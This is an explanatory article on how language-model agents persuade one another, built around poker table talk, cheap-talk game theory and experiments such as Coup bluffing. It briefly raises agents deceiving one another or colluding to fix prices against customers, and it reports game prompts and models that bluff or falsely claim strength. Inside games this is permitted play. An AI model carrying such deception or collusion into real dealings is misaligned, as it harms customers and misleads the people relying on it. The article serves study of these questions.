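# Persuasion between language-model agents, and when it changes what they do

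## Agents that can both talk and act

Persuasion between language-model agents is the influence one AI system has on another through the text it sends. A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Companies and researchers now build models into agents, which are larger systems that pursue goals and use software tools. These agents meet in games, markets and shared online workspaces, where they can send messages as well as make moves. How often one agent's messages change what another does bears on whether agents can cooperate, and on whether they will deceive one another or fix prices against their customers.

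An agent is a language model that has a goal and can take actions in an environment as well as produce text. Definitions vary. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the methods page of a survey of 30 agent products, lists autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the world through tools, and generality, which means handling vague instructions and new tasks. A poker-playing agent has little generality because it has one task with fixed rules, but its bets count as actions because they move chips.

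The harness is the software around the model. It shows the model the state of the environment, passes on messages and carries out moves. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, but acknowledges that engineers have not settled on the terms. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and handles its replies. Either way, a test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. If an agent seems to ignore its opponents, the harness may never have passed on their messages.

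### One decision at the poker table

In Texas Hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Players bet chips into a pot, which goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from their own cards and the shared ones. A player who faces a bet can fold, giving up the hand and any chips already in the pot; call, matching the bet to stay in; or raise, betting more so that the others must match the larger sum or fold. With no bet to match, a player can check, staying in without betting. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot and need not show any cards, so a player with weak cards can bluff by betting as if they were strong, and win if the others fold.

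In poker, an agent can make its opponents fold by betting, without saying anything. In a hand logged in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash held a small pair and a chance at a flush, and bet 450 chips into a pot of 900. GPT-5 Mini, which also held a low pair, folded, recording that it had "poor equity" (a poor chance of winning). DeepSeek V3.2 then folded too.

In most computer poker, players communicate only through the size and timing of their bets, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) classes poker as a "choice-focusing" game, in which participants say little or nothing, as opposed to "communication-focusing" games such as Diplomacy and Werewolf, in which talk is a large part of the play. Poker with a chat channel falls somewhere between the two, because the rules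 and payoffs stay exact but the players can say whatever they like.

The website *Poker Arena*, where people and AI players can sit at the same table, has such a channel and publishes the prompt its agents receive. In the sample scene, an agent named Alice holds the ace of spades and the king of hearts. The shared cards are a king, a nine and a four, so she has a pair of kings, a strong hand. The pot is 120 chips and one opponent, Bob, is still in. Suppose Bob now bets 80 and says, "I have three nines. You should fold."

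The harness first turns all this into text. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes this step as a prompt template, a function that converts the state of the game into ordinary language. Alice's prompt lists her cards, the shared cards, everyone's chips, the pot (now 200), the bets so far, the moves open to her and, under a heading for table talk, Bob's sentence. She can't see Bob's face or hear his tone of voice. The prompt includes both his bet and his remark, but only the bet is sure to be true, because the harness recorded it as a move in the game. The harness's record of the remark shows only that Bob sent it.

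The prompt has to be complete, because the model keeps no memory between calls. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), a research platform that shares the website's name but has no table talk, rebuilds the prompt at every decision and discards it afterwards. The agent keeps only a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which it may rewrite after each hand. In such a harness, a threat that Bob made three hands ago can affect the agent's current decision only if the notes still record it.

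Alice may then reason before she moves, and on both platforms her opponents cannot see this reasoning. Singla and colleagues give a real example in which a Claude model held two aces with 250 chips in the pot. It wrote that it wanted to make opponents with unfinished flushes pay to continue and to win chips from weaker pairs, and it bet 130. In her reasoning, Alice might treat Bob's remark as a sign of strength or as an obvious bluff, or she might not mention it.

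Alice's reply ends with a tool call, a structured message that specifies one of the permitted moves. If she folds, she loses the 40 chips she has already put in, and Bob takes the pot. If she calls, she adds 80 chips and plays on for a pot of 280. If she raises, Bob must put in more chips or fold. The harness then moves the chips, posts anything Alice chose to say in reply, and writes the next prompt.

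A fold in the record may not be the agent's choice, which can distort a count of how often talk works. When a reply arrives in the wrong format, the harness that Singla and colleagues built tries two ways of recovering the intended move and, if both fail, checks or folds for the agent. It also folds for any agent that takes longer than two minutes. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, makes an agent lose its small poker game immediately if its answer is badly formatted. A count of folds that follow a threat should exclude such cases.

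The other is the wording of the instructions. The website's prompt urges every agent to use talk as a weapon and warns that opponents are "trying to manipulate you," so an agent that ignores Bob is partly following its instructions.

### Saying, believing and doing

Bob's sentence could change what Alice says (she might answer that he probably does have the nines), what she believes (the probability she gives to his having them), and what she does (she might fold instead of calling). A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a travel agent reports "Your flight has been booked," but all that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

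Belief is the hardest of the three to observe, since asking an agent what it believes only produces more speech. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the numerical vectors inside a language model just before it chose a move. They tested a simplified poker game and two other kinds of game. In four of five comparisons, the probes identified the hidden fact more accurately than the model's own verbal answer did. The models used this information poorly, since acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. These were open-weight models of modest size, and a probe can show only that information is present in readable form, not that the model relies on it. Still, the result makes it quite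 possible that a remark could change an agent's estimate of the cards without changing its move.

The last step, from a stated decision to the move, seems to be the reliable one. In Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, agents playing Texas Hold'em wrote out their reasoning and then stated a decision on a labelled line. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a different move from the one it had stated in 0.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. When Wang's software had to guess Haiku's decision from loose prose instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 26%, mostly because the prose mentioned several possible moves in passing. The agents stated these decisions to the harness, so the results don't show whether agents keep the promises they make to each other.

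The mismatch came earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the agent estimated its chances plausibly, stated the correct rule and then announced a decision that broke it. Of these lapses, 99.5% were on the cautious side. In one, the agent put its chance of winning at 42% when a call needed only 16.7%. Its own rule implied a raise, but it called. This caution makes the effect of threats harder to study, because an agent that folds after Bob's remark might have folded without it.

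With these distinctions in place, four terms are easier to pin down.

- **Persuasion** is changing what others think or do by communicating with them. Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program from Meta, persuaded human players by proposing moves that helped both sides, as Feng and colleagues recount. Where a message leads its recipient to take an action it had not intended to take, this is action-level persuasion. A shift in the views or preferences that an agent reports is a stance change, whether or not its actions follow.
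- **Manipulation** is influence that works by deceiving the recipient or exploiting a weakness, and not by giving good reasons. An agent that claims to hold "the nuts", the best possible hand, when it has nothing is attempting it.
- **Cooperation** is acting together for mutual benefit. In GovSim, a simulation that Feng and colleagues describe, agents draw on a shared resource over many turns and talk about how to divide it; negotiation made up 62% of the dialogue.
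- **Collusion** is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of a third party. Two players who secretly agree never to raise each other, so as to squeeze a third, are colluding.

The same sentence can be honest advice or manipulation. If Bob holds three nines, "you should fold" is honest and good advice, because three nines beat a pair of kings. If he holds nothing, it is manipulation. Alice cannot tell which it is from the words alone. Bob loses nothing by saying them and is not bound by them, and economists call such communication cheap talk.

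### The claim that agents heed actions over words

In October 2025, a developer called zie1ony described experiments with poker agents in the Hacker News discussion *Poker Tournament for LLMs* (SweetSoftPillow, 2025). The developer wrote that chat between the agents was fun to watch, but that it was hard to devise a strategy for one agent to convince the others to fold. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were "more focused on actions rather than what others say." The comment contains no counts, and zie1ony said more experiments were needed.

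There are two claims in this:

1. Agents give more weight to what other players do than to what they say.
2. Agents are hard to talk out of a move.

An agent that attends mainly to others' actions can still be persuaded by what they say. Suppose that Alice treats Bob's bet as far better evidence than his remark. If her decision is close, the remark may still lead her to fold. Conversely, an agent that looked only at its own cards would be very hard to talk out of a move, without attending to anyone's actions.

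In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared each belief with two calculated answers, one based only on the visible cards and one that also accounted for what the opponent's bets implied. The model's beliefs were closer to the answer based only on the cards. The difference was small and the model is now old, but the result shows that an agent can underuse its opponent's actions. If such an agent also ignored table talk, that would be poor evidence that it gave more weight to actions than to words.

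An agent can pay attention to actions without paying less attention to statements. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the leading models at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, pick out inconsistencies between a player's public claims and votes. To do that, a model must follow the claims closely.

When an agent cannot get anyone to fold, its opponents may be stubborn, or it may just be bad at talking. Also, zie1ony's explanation relies on the agents' written reasoning, and Wang's results suggest that such reasoning is an imperfect guide to how agents decide.

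### What each kind of evidence can settle

Game logs, controlled comparisons and observations of deployed agents answer different questions, and much confusion comes from using one where another is needed. A log can show that Bob spoke and Alice then folded, but not that she folded because he spoke, since she might have folded to the bet alone. Luck also makes logs harder to interpret. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call variance a fundamental challenge in judging poker play and use a statistical correction that reaches the same confidence with a tenth of the hands. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI players, deals hands in pairs from the same shuffled deck with the seats rotated, so that the luck cancels out. Both methods help show who plays better, but they don't isolate the effect of a remark. To do that, a researcher has to hold the cards and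 bets fixed, run the decision many times with and without Bob's remark, and compare how often Alice folds. Zie1ony recommends something close to this, placing agents in prepared situations (one with a weak hand, the other with a strong one) instead of paying for thousands of random deals. Such a comparison can identify a cause, but only for the models, prompts and situations in it. Only observation of deployed systems can show whether agents sway one another in ordinary use, with real money or real work at stake, but the observer seldom knows what an agent would have done without the message.

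## When a message should change an action, in theory

How often messages make an agent fold is hard to interpret without some idea of how often they should. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others do, offers a standard. It describes players who reason perfectly, which language models don't, but comparing the models with those players makes their behaviour easier to judge. In poker, a short calculation gives the standard.

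### The price of a call

Suppose Alice and Bob have reached the last betting round. All five shared cards are face up, the pot holds 100 chips, and Bob bets 50. To keep things simple, Alice can only call or fold. Based on her own cards, the shared cards and Bob's bet, she puts her chance of holding the better hand at 40%.

Folding costs her nothing further, since the chips she put in earlier already belong to the pot. Calling risks 50 chips to win 150, the 100 in the pot plus Bob's 50. If *p* is her probability of winning, a call earns on average

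150*p* − 50(1 − *p*)

chips, which is above zero whenever *p* is above 25%. At 40% the call earns 30 chips, so she should make it, even though she will probably lose the hand.

Now Bob adds, "You should fold." The pot is still 100 and the call still costs 50, so the remark should make Alice fold only if it lowers her estimate of winning below 25%. We can work out how strong the evidence must be with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Alice's odds of winning are 2:3 (40 to 60), and she is indifferent between calling and folding at 1:3 (25 to 75), so the remark must more than halve her odds. It does so if Bob is more than twice as likely to make it when he has her beaten as when he does not, which statisticians would describe as a likelihood ratio above two.

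In 100 hands like this one, Bob is ahead in 60 and behind in 40. If he makes the remark in 48 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, Alice hears it 64 times and is ahead in 16 of them, or 25%. If he makes it at the same rate whether he is ahead or behind, in 48 of the 60 and 32 of the 40, she hears it 80 times and is ahead in 32, which is the same 40% she started with. The ratio is then one, and she should play as though Bob had said nothing.

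How persuasive a remark has to be depends on how close the decision already was. Facing the same bet, an Alice who gave herself a 30% chance of winning should fold at a ratio of about 1.3. At 60% she would need a ratio of 4.5, and at 80% she would need 12. For the overcautious Claude Haiku agent in Wang's example, the ratio would have to be about 3.6. An experimenter who tests table talk mostly on agents with good hands will find that they are rightly hard to persuade.

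Bob can also get Alice to fold by betting more. If he bets 400 into the same pot of 100, she must risk 400 to win 500, and the threshold rises to 400/900, or 44%. At 40% she should fold, even if her opinion of Bob's cards hasn't changed, because calling now loses 40 chips on average. Unlike talk, which changes only beliefs, a bet changes the chance of winning she needs to justify a call. It may change her beliefs too, and a very large bet usually does. For a bet of *B* chips the threshold is *B*/(100 + 2*B*), which reaches Alice's 40% at a bet of 200 and stays below 50% however large the bet. If she is sure she will win more than half the time, Bob therefore has to change her beliefs to make folding her better choice.

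This complicates zie1ony's observation that poker agents attend more to actions than to words. An agent that folds to a bet of 400 but ignores a threat may simply have calculated that calling wasn't worth 400, rather than judged the bet to be better evidence than the threat.

### Babbling

A bluffer's remarks should match an honest player's because the players would adapt to any difference. Suppose Alice tended to fold when Bob told her to. Bob would then say it when he was behind, and keep quiet when he was ahead and wanted her to call. That would make the remark a reason to call, but if Alice treated it as one, Bob would start saying it with his good hands instead. They would stop adjusting only when Bob's words had no connection with his cards and Alice ignored them.

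Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Here Alice gains nothing by listening to Bob's words, which are noise, and because she ignores them, he gains nothing by choosing them more carefully. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of an MIT course on game theory, shows that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium leaves both players exactly as well off as babbling would.

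Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the players want the same thing. The speaker has no reason to send informative messages if the listener ignores them, and the listener has no reason to pay attention if the messages are uninformative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept this logic but call the result absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from a message's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

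### Where interests overlap

Two-player poker is unusual because the players have no common interest. According to the Nobel Prize committee (2005), Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) turned attention away from zero-sum games such as chess, on the grounds that almost all real decisions among several people mix common and conflicting interests. When players share some interests, talk can start to affect what they do.

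Farrell and Rabin describe a firm, Rayco, with two jobs to fill and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two equally likely. It gains 1 by putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If she says nothing, Rayco should give her the undemanding job, which gains it 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Suppose Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability. Then she has no reason to lie and Rayco has no reason to doubt her, so saying "my ability is high" gets her the demanding job. Her message changes Rayco's action even though sending it doesn't itself reduce her payoff. But if the demanding job is so well paid that Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from the same sentence, because she would say it in either case.

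Most situations lie between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment. In its model, a sender knows some quantity and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects how both fare. Suppose Sally, the sender, knows her ability on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants Rayco, the receiver, to think it is higher than it is by a small amount *b*. Exact reporting then breaks down, because if Rayco believed her figures, she would add *b* to them, and if Rayco subtracted something to correct for this, she would add that too.

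Vague reports can still be credible, though. Suppose Sally can say only "low" or "high", all abilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and what it wanted. The equations in Wolitzky's lecture put the dividing line between the two words at ½ − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. Rayco then treats her as a 0.15 if she says "low", the middle of the lower range, and as a 0.65 if she says "high". A Sally whose ability is 0.3 wants Rayco to take her for a 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates. A Sally below the line prefers to say "low", because "high" would overstate her ability by too much.

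As *b* shrinks, the sender can be more precise. Three distinct messages are possible when *b* is below 1/12, but when *b* is ¼ or above, messages carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that under their assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired errors in one of the proofs in a *Corrigendum*, and the theorem stands. So an agent that reports vaguely to another may be speaking as precisely as it can while remaining believable, rather than being evasive.

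Talk can be informative even when the speaker always wants the same action. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants to make a sale, but doesn't care which good the buyer chooses. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer learns nothing from "Both are excellent", but can believe "The first is better than the second" because the seller has no reason to favour either. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

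### Talking about plans

Agents often talk about what they are going to do, and the speaker controls whether such statements come true. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for them. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out.

Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together and can choose between two equally good restaurants (Farrell and Rabin's version has four, one of which is worse). Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

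| | Roberto: restaurant 1 | Roberto: restaurant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: restaurant 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan: restaurant 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

"I'm going to restaurant 2" passes both tests. Susan wants Roberto to believe it only if she is going there, and if he believes it, she has every reason to go. Roberto should therefore change his plans based on this message alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma the same kind of sentence fails. Here the two are choosing how hard to work on a joint project.

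| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever Roberto does, Susan's payoff is one higher if she slacks, and the same holds for him. Her message "I will put in high effort" is not self-committing, because she would slack even if he believed it. It is not self-signalling either, because she wants him to work hard whatever she means to do. Even if her message fully convinced Roberto, he would still do best by slacking.

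The stag hunt passes only one of the two tests. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag, which they can catch only together, or rabbits, which either can catch alone.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis says "I'll hunt stag" and Calliope believes it, Artemis should hunt stag, so the message is self-committing. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann objects that Artemis would say this even if she meant to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. The announcement would then be equally likely from a stag hunter and a rabbit hunter, and Calliope should ignore it for the same reason that Alice ignores Bob. Farrell and Rabin find this objection forceful but suspect that talk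 would still help a good deal.

Experiments with people mostly support them. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had students in Barcelona play three versions of the game for money. Without messages, they chose the equivalent of hunting stag 35% of the time. When one player could first send a written note of intent, receivers who got a stag message chose stag 94% of the time, and senders kept to it equally often. With these payoffs, a player needs at most a 7/8 chance that the other will choose stag to make stag the better choice, so receivers did better by believing the note. The effect depended on the order of events. When receivers knew that the sender had fixed an action before writing the note, stag play after a stag message fell to 52%, and overall results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no messages. Aumann's argument seems to apply best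 to a speaker who has already decided. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same notes, students promised to cooperate 80% of the time and defected 90% of the time, so the stag results were not just a matter of students keeping their word.

When both players want to talk, their messages can cancel out. If two people would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where, each can credibly announce a preferred plan, which leaves them still disagreeing. Talk helps with such problems, but *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that in a symmetric equilibrium of such a game, even a small amount of conflict rules out complete coordination.

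### Making words cost something, or binding them in advance

When words alone aren't credible, a speaker can back a claim with an action that wouldn't be worth taking if the claim were false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works with education. In its example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to an employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Getting *y* units of education costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A low-productivity worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so they do better to take the wage of 1. A high-productivity worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study. The employer is therefore right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though education doesn't increase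 productivity in this model.

The cost has to differ between the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, both would make the same choice and a diploma wouldn't distinguish them. Bob's bet partly meets this condition. He puts in the same 50 chips with any hand, but a call costs him those chips when he is bluffing and wins him 50 more when he isn't. If his hand can't win when called, a bluff of 50 into a pot of 100 has to succeed a third of the time to break even, and a bluff of 400 has to succeed 80% of the time. Bob can still bluff, so his bet is imperfect evidence, but it puts his chips at risk and the remark doesn't.

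A speaker can also give up the freedom to choose what to say. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and the prosecutor wants convictions. Before learning anything about the case, the prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result honestly. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She is right to do so even though she knows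 how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The report is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. This likelihood ratio turns odds of 3:7 into even odds, and the prosecutor has arranged for it to be no higher than that. The persuasion works only because the prosecutor commits to a reporting rule before seeing the evidence. A prosecutor who could choose the wording afterward would declare everyone guilty, and the judge would ignore the report.

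Suppose Bob commits to a rule before the cards are dealt, perhaps by having a published program speak for him. The program says "You should fold" whenever he is ahead and half the time when he is behind. The remark is therefore twice as likely when he is ahead, a ratio just high enough to make Alice willing to fold. In 100 hands she hears it 80 times and folds each time, whereas without it she would have called every bet. If she always calls, Bob wins 150 chips in 60 hands and loses 50 in 40, for an average of 70. Under the new rule he wins 100 chips in 80 hands and loses 50 in the other 20, when the program's silence reveals that he is behind and she calls, so his average is still 70. Alice can always ignore him, so in a zero-sum game his information cannot leave her worse off, and he cannot profit from providing it. Talk can therefore make a player fold more often without hurting her.

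In slides on experiments with these models, Frechette (2017) sorts them by whether the listener can verify the message and how far the speaker commits. In cheap talk, the message is unverifiable and the speaker makes no commitment. In Bayesian persuasion, the message is still unverifiable, but the speaker commits fully. In disclosure models, the speaker makes no commitment but the message is verifiable, so the usual assumption is that agents can withhold information but not lie (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). Deployed agents will often fall somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models one such case, in which a central bank sometimes issues its honest official report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. With language models, researchers have used Bayesian persuasion mainly to measure and train persuaders,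 as in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025).

### Repetition and reputation

Cheap talk is more credible when the speaker will need the listener's trust again. In the joint project above, suppose Susan and Roberto agree to work hard until one of them slacks, and to slack forever after that. If Susan breaks the agreement, she gains one point in that round (8 instead of 7) but loses one point in every later round (6 instead of 7). If after each round there is at least an even chance of another, she expects to lose at least as much as she gains, so she has reason to keep her word. Her promise is then self-committing, though it was not in a single round.

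It still isn't self-signalling, because Susan would like Roberto to trust her for a round even if she plans to cheat. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a firm that tells a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like its rival to agree even if it doesn't intend to cut its own output. They argue that the invitation still isn't harmless and that antitrust law rightly discourages it.

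A speaker's record can also show what kind of speaker it is. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful, and even an enemy may benefit from behaving this way for a while. When the stakes rise, however, an enemy may at some point gain more by using its reputation to tell one large lie. Spence notes that job applicants are usually in the market too rarely to build such a record, and that signalling costs take its place.

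Reputation also depends on the listener's memory, which for a language-model agent may consist only of its notes. If Alice's notes leave out what Bob said, she can't punish his lies or reward his honesty, so he has less reason to be honest.

### What to expect of agents

The theory predicts that talk will do little between two players in a zero-sum game. Two-player poker for a single pot is the clearest case. Adding a third player changes this, since two of the three may share an interest in getting the other out. Players in larger contests with a single winner may share interests in the same way. In *Cooperate to Compete* by O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), agents played a four-player game of conquest with no binding deals. Those that could not negotiate won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% for those that could.

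Talk should work best where interests align and the players mainly need to know one another's plans. It should have little effect in a prisoner's dilemma unless the game repeats, and it may or may not help in a stag hunt. Experiments are needed to show how far models follow this pattern. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) points out that neither theory nor human behaviour settles the question, because a model's actions may change in response to the text itself, whatever it reveals about the sender.

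Words should also count for more where there is little else to go on. A poker player can weigh a remark against the cards, the bets and the price of calling. In a seven-player game of Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves and the group must vote somebody out. At the start a villager has no reason to suspect any of the other six more than the rest, so an accusation that is even slightly more likely to be aimed at a werewolf than at a villager is enough to break the tie. The accuser may be lying, but four of the other six players are on the villager's side, so testimony is worth something on average. Listeners can also check several witnesses against one another. Wolitzky shows that if two speakers know the truth, and the listener can respond to a contradiction between them in a way both would hate, there is an equilibrium in which both are honest.

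An agent that calls Bob's bet whatever he says may be playing well. A perfect player would ignore table talk from a perfect opponent, and an agent that was easily swayed by it would be weaker. But real opponents may not be perfect liars. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than the theory predicts. If models trained to be honest also lie less than predicted when they play, their remarks will contain information, and an agent that ignores them will win fewer chips than it could.

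An experimenter can distinguish an agent that weighs messages well from one that ignores them by making the messages informative. Suppose Alice's notes show, over a long run of similar hands, that Bob said "You should fold" in 90% of the hands in which he was ahead and in 10% of those in which he was behind, and nothing suggests he has changed his habits. His message is now nine times as likely when he is ahead as when he is behind, so her 40% chance should drop to about 7%. If an agent called despite Bob's message when it knew nothing about him but folds when it has these notes, it was weighing his messages in both cases. If it calls even with the notes, it is ignoring them.

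## Poker and Coup: can one model talk another into folding?

No published experiment appears to compare how often language models fold with and without table talk, so nobody has directly tested zie1ony's impression that they are hard to talk into folding. The available evidence comes from public poker tables, a small study of the bluffing card game Coup, and research on how models turn what they see into actions. At most of the poker tables, the models never read each other's words.

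### Chat that only the spectators read

*Una mesa de póker con GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini y Grok* (Alvy, January 2026) describes LLM Holdem, a website built by poker enthusiast Jason Yang, where two versions of Claude played against GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Alvy found the chat more entertaining than the results. The chat is a feed of each model's moves and reasoning, written for spectators. The models appear to receive the betting history of the current hand but nothing their opponents have written, so GPT would not see a comment from Claude that it was hoping to complete a straight.

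Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models compete at games, added poker in February 2026. The leading models played heads-up (one against one) no-limit hold'em, in which a player may bet any or all of their chips. Kelly announced it as a test of inferring hidden cards, adapting to an opponent's style and quantifying uncertainty, and didn't mention any way for the models to message each other. The platform's Werewolf games, by contrast, are played entirely through conversation.

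PokerBattle, the tournament that prompted zie1ony's comment, had no chat between players either. Nine chatbots played for five days and OpenAI's o3 won, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Each model saw the players' positions and chips, its own cards, statistics on how the others had played, and its own notes about them, according to a list quoted by a commenter in the thread that SweetSoftPillow started. Some readers were disappointed, and one had assumed that communication was the point.

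On dev.fun, which runs competitions for AI agents, each poker move comes with a short message explaining how the agent reads the hand. dev.fun's *game modes* explains that the public stream is delayed by one hand so that agents can't read each other's chat during play and exploit it. So the designers expected messages to affect play, but they were worried about leaks rather than persuasion. For example, an agent that says it is calling with a weak pair invites its opponents to bet more.

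### Tables with real table talk

At the website *Poker Arena*, opponents see each other's remarks before they act. The prompt suggests that agents claim a great hand when they have nothing, so that opponents fold, and act nervous when they have a strong one, so that opponents call. Since every agent gets the same advice and can expect the others to follow it, their remarks may well end up revealing nothing about their hands. The prompt also tells agents to speak with every action, so there are few silent bets for comparison. The site doesn't publish fold rates.

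*Texas Hold LLM*, a hobby project begun in September 2025, uses one prompt for choosing a move and optionally speaking, another for answering remarks, and a third for comments and notes at the end of the hand. After five tournaments, its developer reported that GPT-4o was far more likely than other models to join the table talk, but did not report whether the talk made any player fold.

Comparing winnings at tables with and without talk wouldn't show whether talk works either, unless the tables played an enormous number of hands. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a benchmark, had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and the model that came first in one seating went out early in another. When different models played the same pair of aces, their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. A commenter in SweetSoftPillow's thread who has worked on poker algorithms quoted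 a finding that even 80,000 games may not be enough to separate two players of considerably different skill. A few remarks could easily have a smaller effect on winnings than that difference in skill.

How much attention a remark deserves also depends on who makes it. *Age of LLM* (2026) collected 1,804 free-form, non-binding messages that models sent in a two-player war game. The prompt only described the rules, yet losing models often claimed strength they didn't have. MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in about half of their messages near the end of games they were losing, while Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never did. A program classified the messages by their vocabulary, so these rates are approximate. Still, a boast from Gemini in that game was much better evidence of strength than the same boast from MiMo. A poker agent that assumes all table talk is equally worthless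 would miss such differences.

### Bluffing in Coup

Saba Imran came closer to an experiment by having six models play 53 games of Coup, some with public discussion and some without. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each of the six players starts with two coins and two hidden character cards, dealt from a deck with three copies of each of five characters. On a turn, a player can take a basic action, such as collecting one coin, or claim to hold a character and use its power. A Duke collects three coins, a Captain steals two from another player, and an Assassin costs three coins to use and makes another player lose a card. Some characters also block attacks. A Contessa, for example, stops an assassination.

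Players may lie about which characters they hold, and anyone may challenge a claim. If the claimant can't show the card, they lose one of their cards. If they can, the challenger loses one. A player can also pay seven coins to launch a coup, which nobody can block, and the target loses a card. The last player with any cards wins.

A bluff in Coup is therefore more like Bob's bet than Bob's remark, because it is part of a move and a player caught bluffing loses a card. Cheap talk was possible only when the discussion channel was on, which let players attach a public comment to a move, perhaps to explain it, support a bluff or taunt someone.

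In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro faced an assassination and claimed to have a Contessa when it didn't, adding, "You're not getting rid of me that easily." Its private reasoning relied on the attacker having only one card left, so a mistaken challenge would put the attacker out of the game. That risk could have stopped the attacker from challenging even without the comment.

Overall, Imran found that bluffs were 7.4% more likely to succeed, meaning nobody challenged them, when discussion was off. If talk had an effect, it made bluffing harder. But the write-up gives no margin of error and doesn't specify whether 7.4% is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. Suppose it is in percentage points, half the games had discussion, each game had ten bluffs, and about half the bluffs succeeded. Even if every bluff were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about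 8.5 points, so chance could explain the result. Claude Opus, which bluffed poorly without discussion and never succeeded with it, may also account for part of the gap.

Imran's explanations conflict with one another. One is that discussion made play more honest, but the models did not bluff less often overall. Failed bluffs were far more common with discussion, which suggests that players caught more lies.

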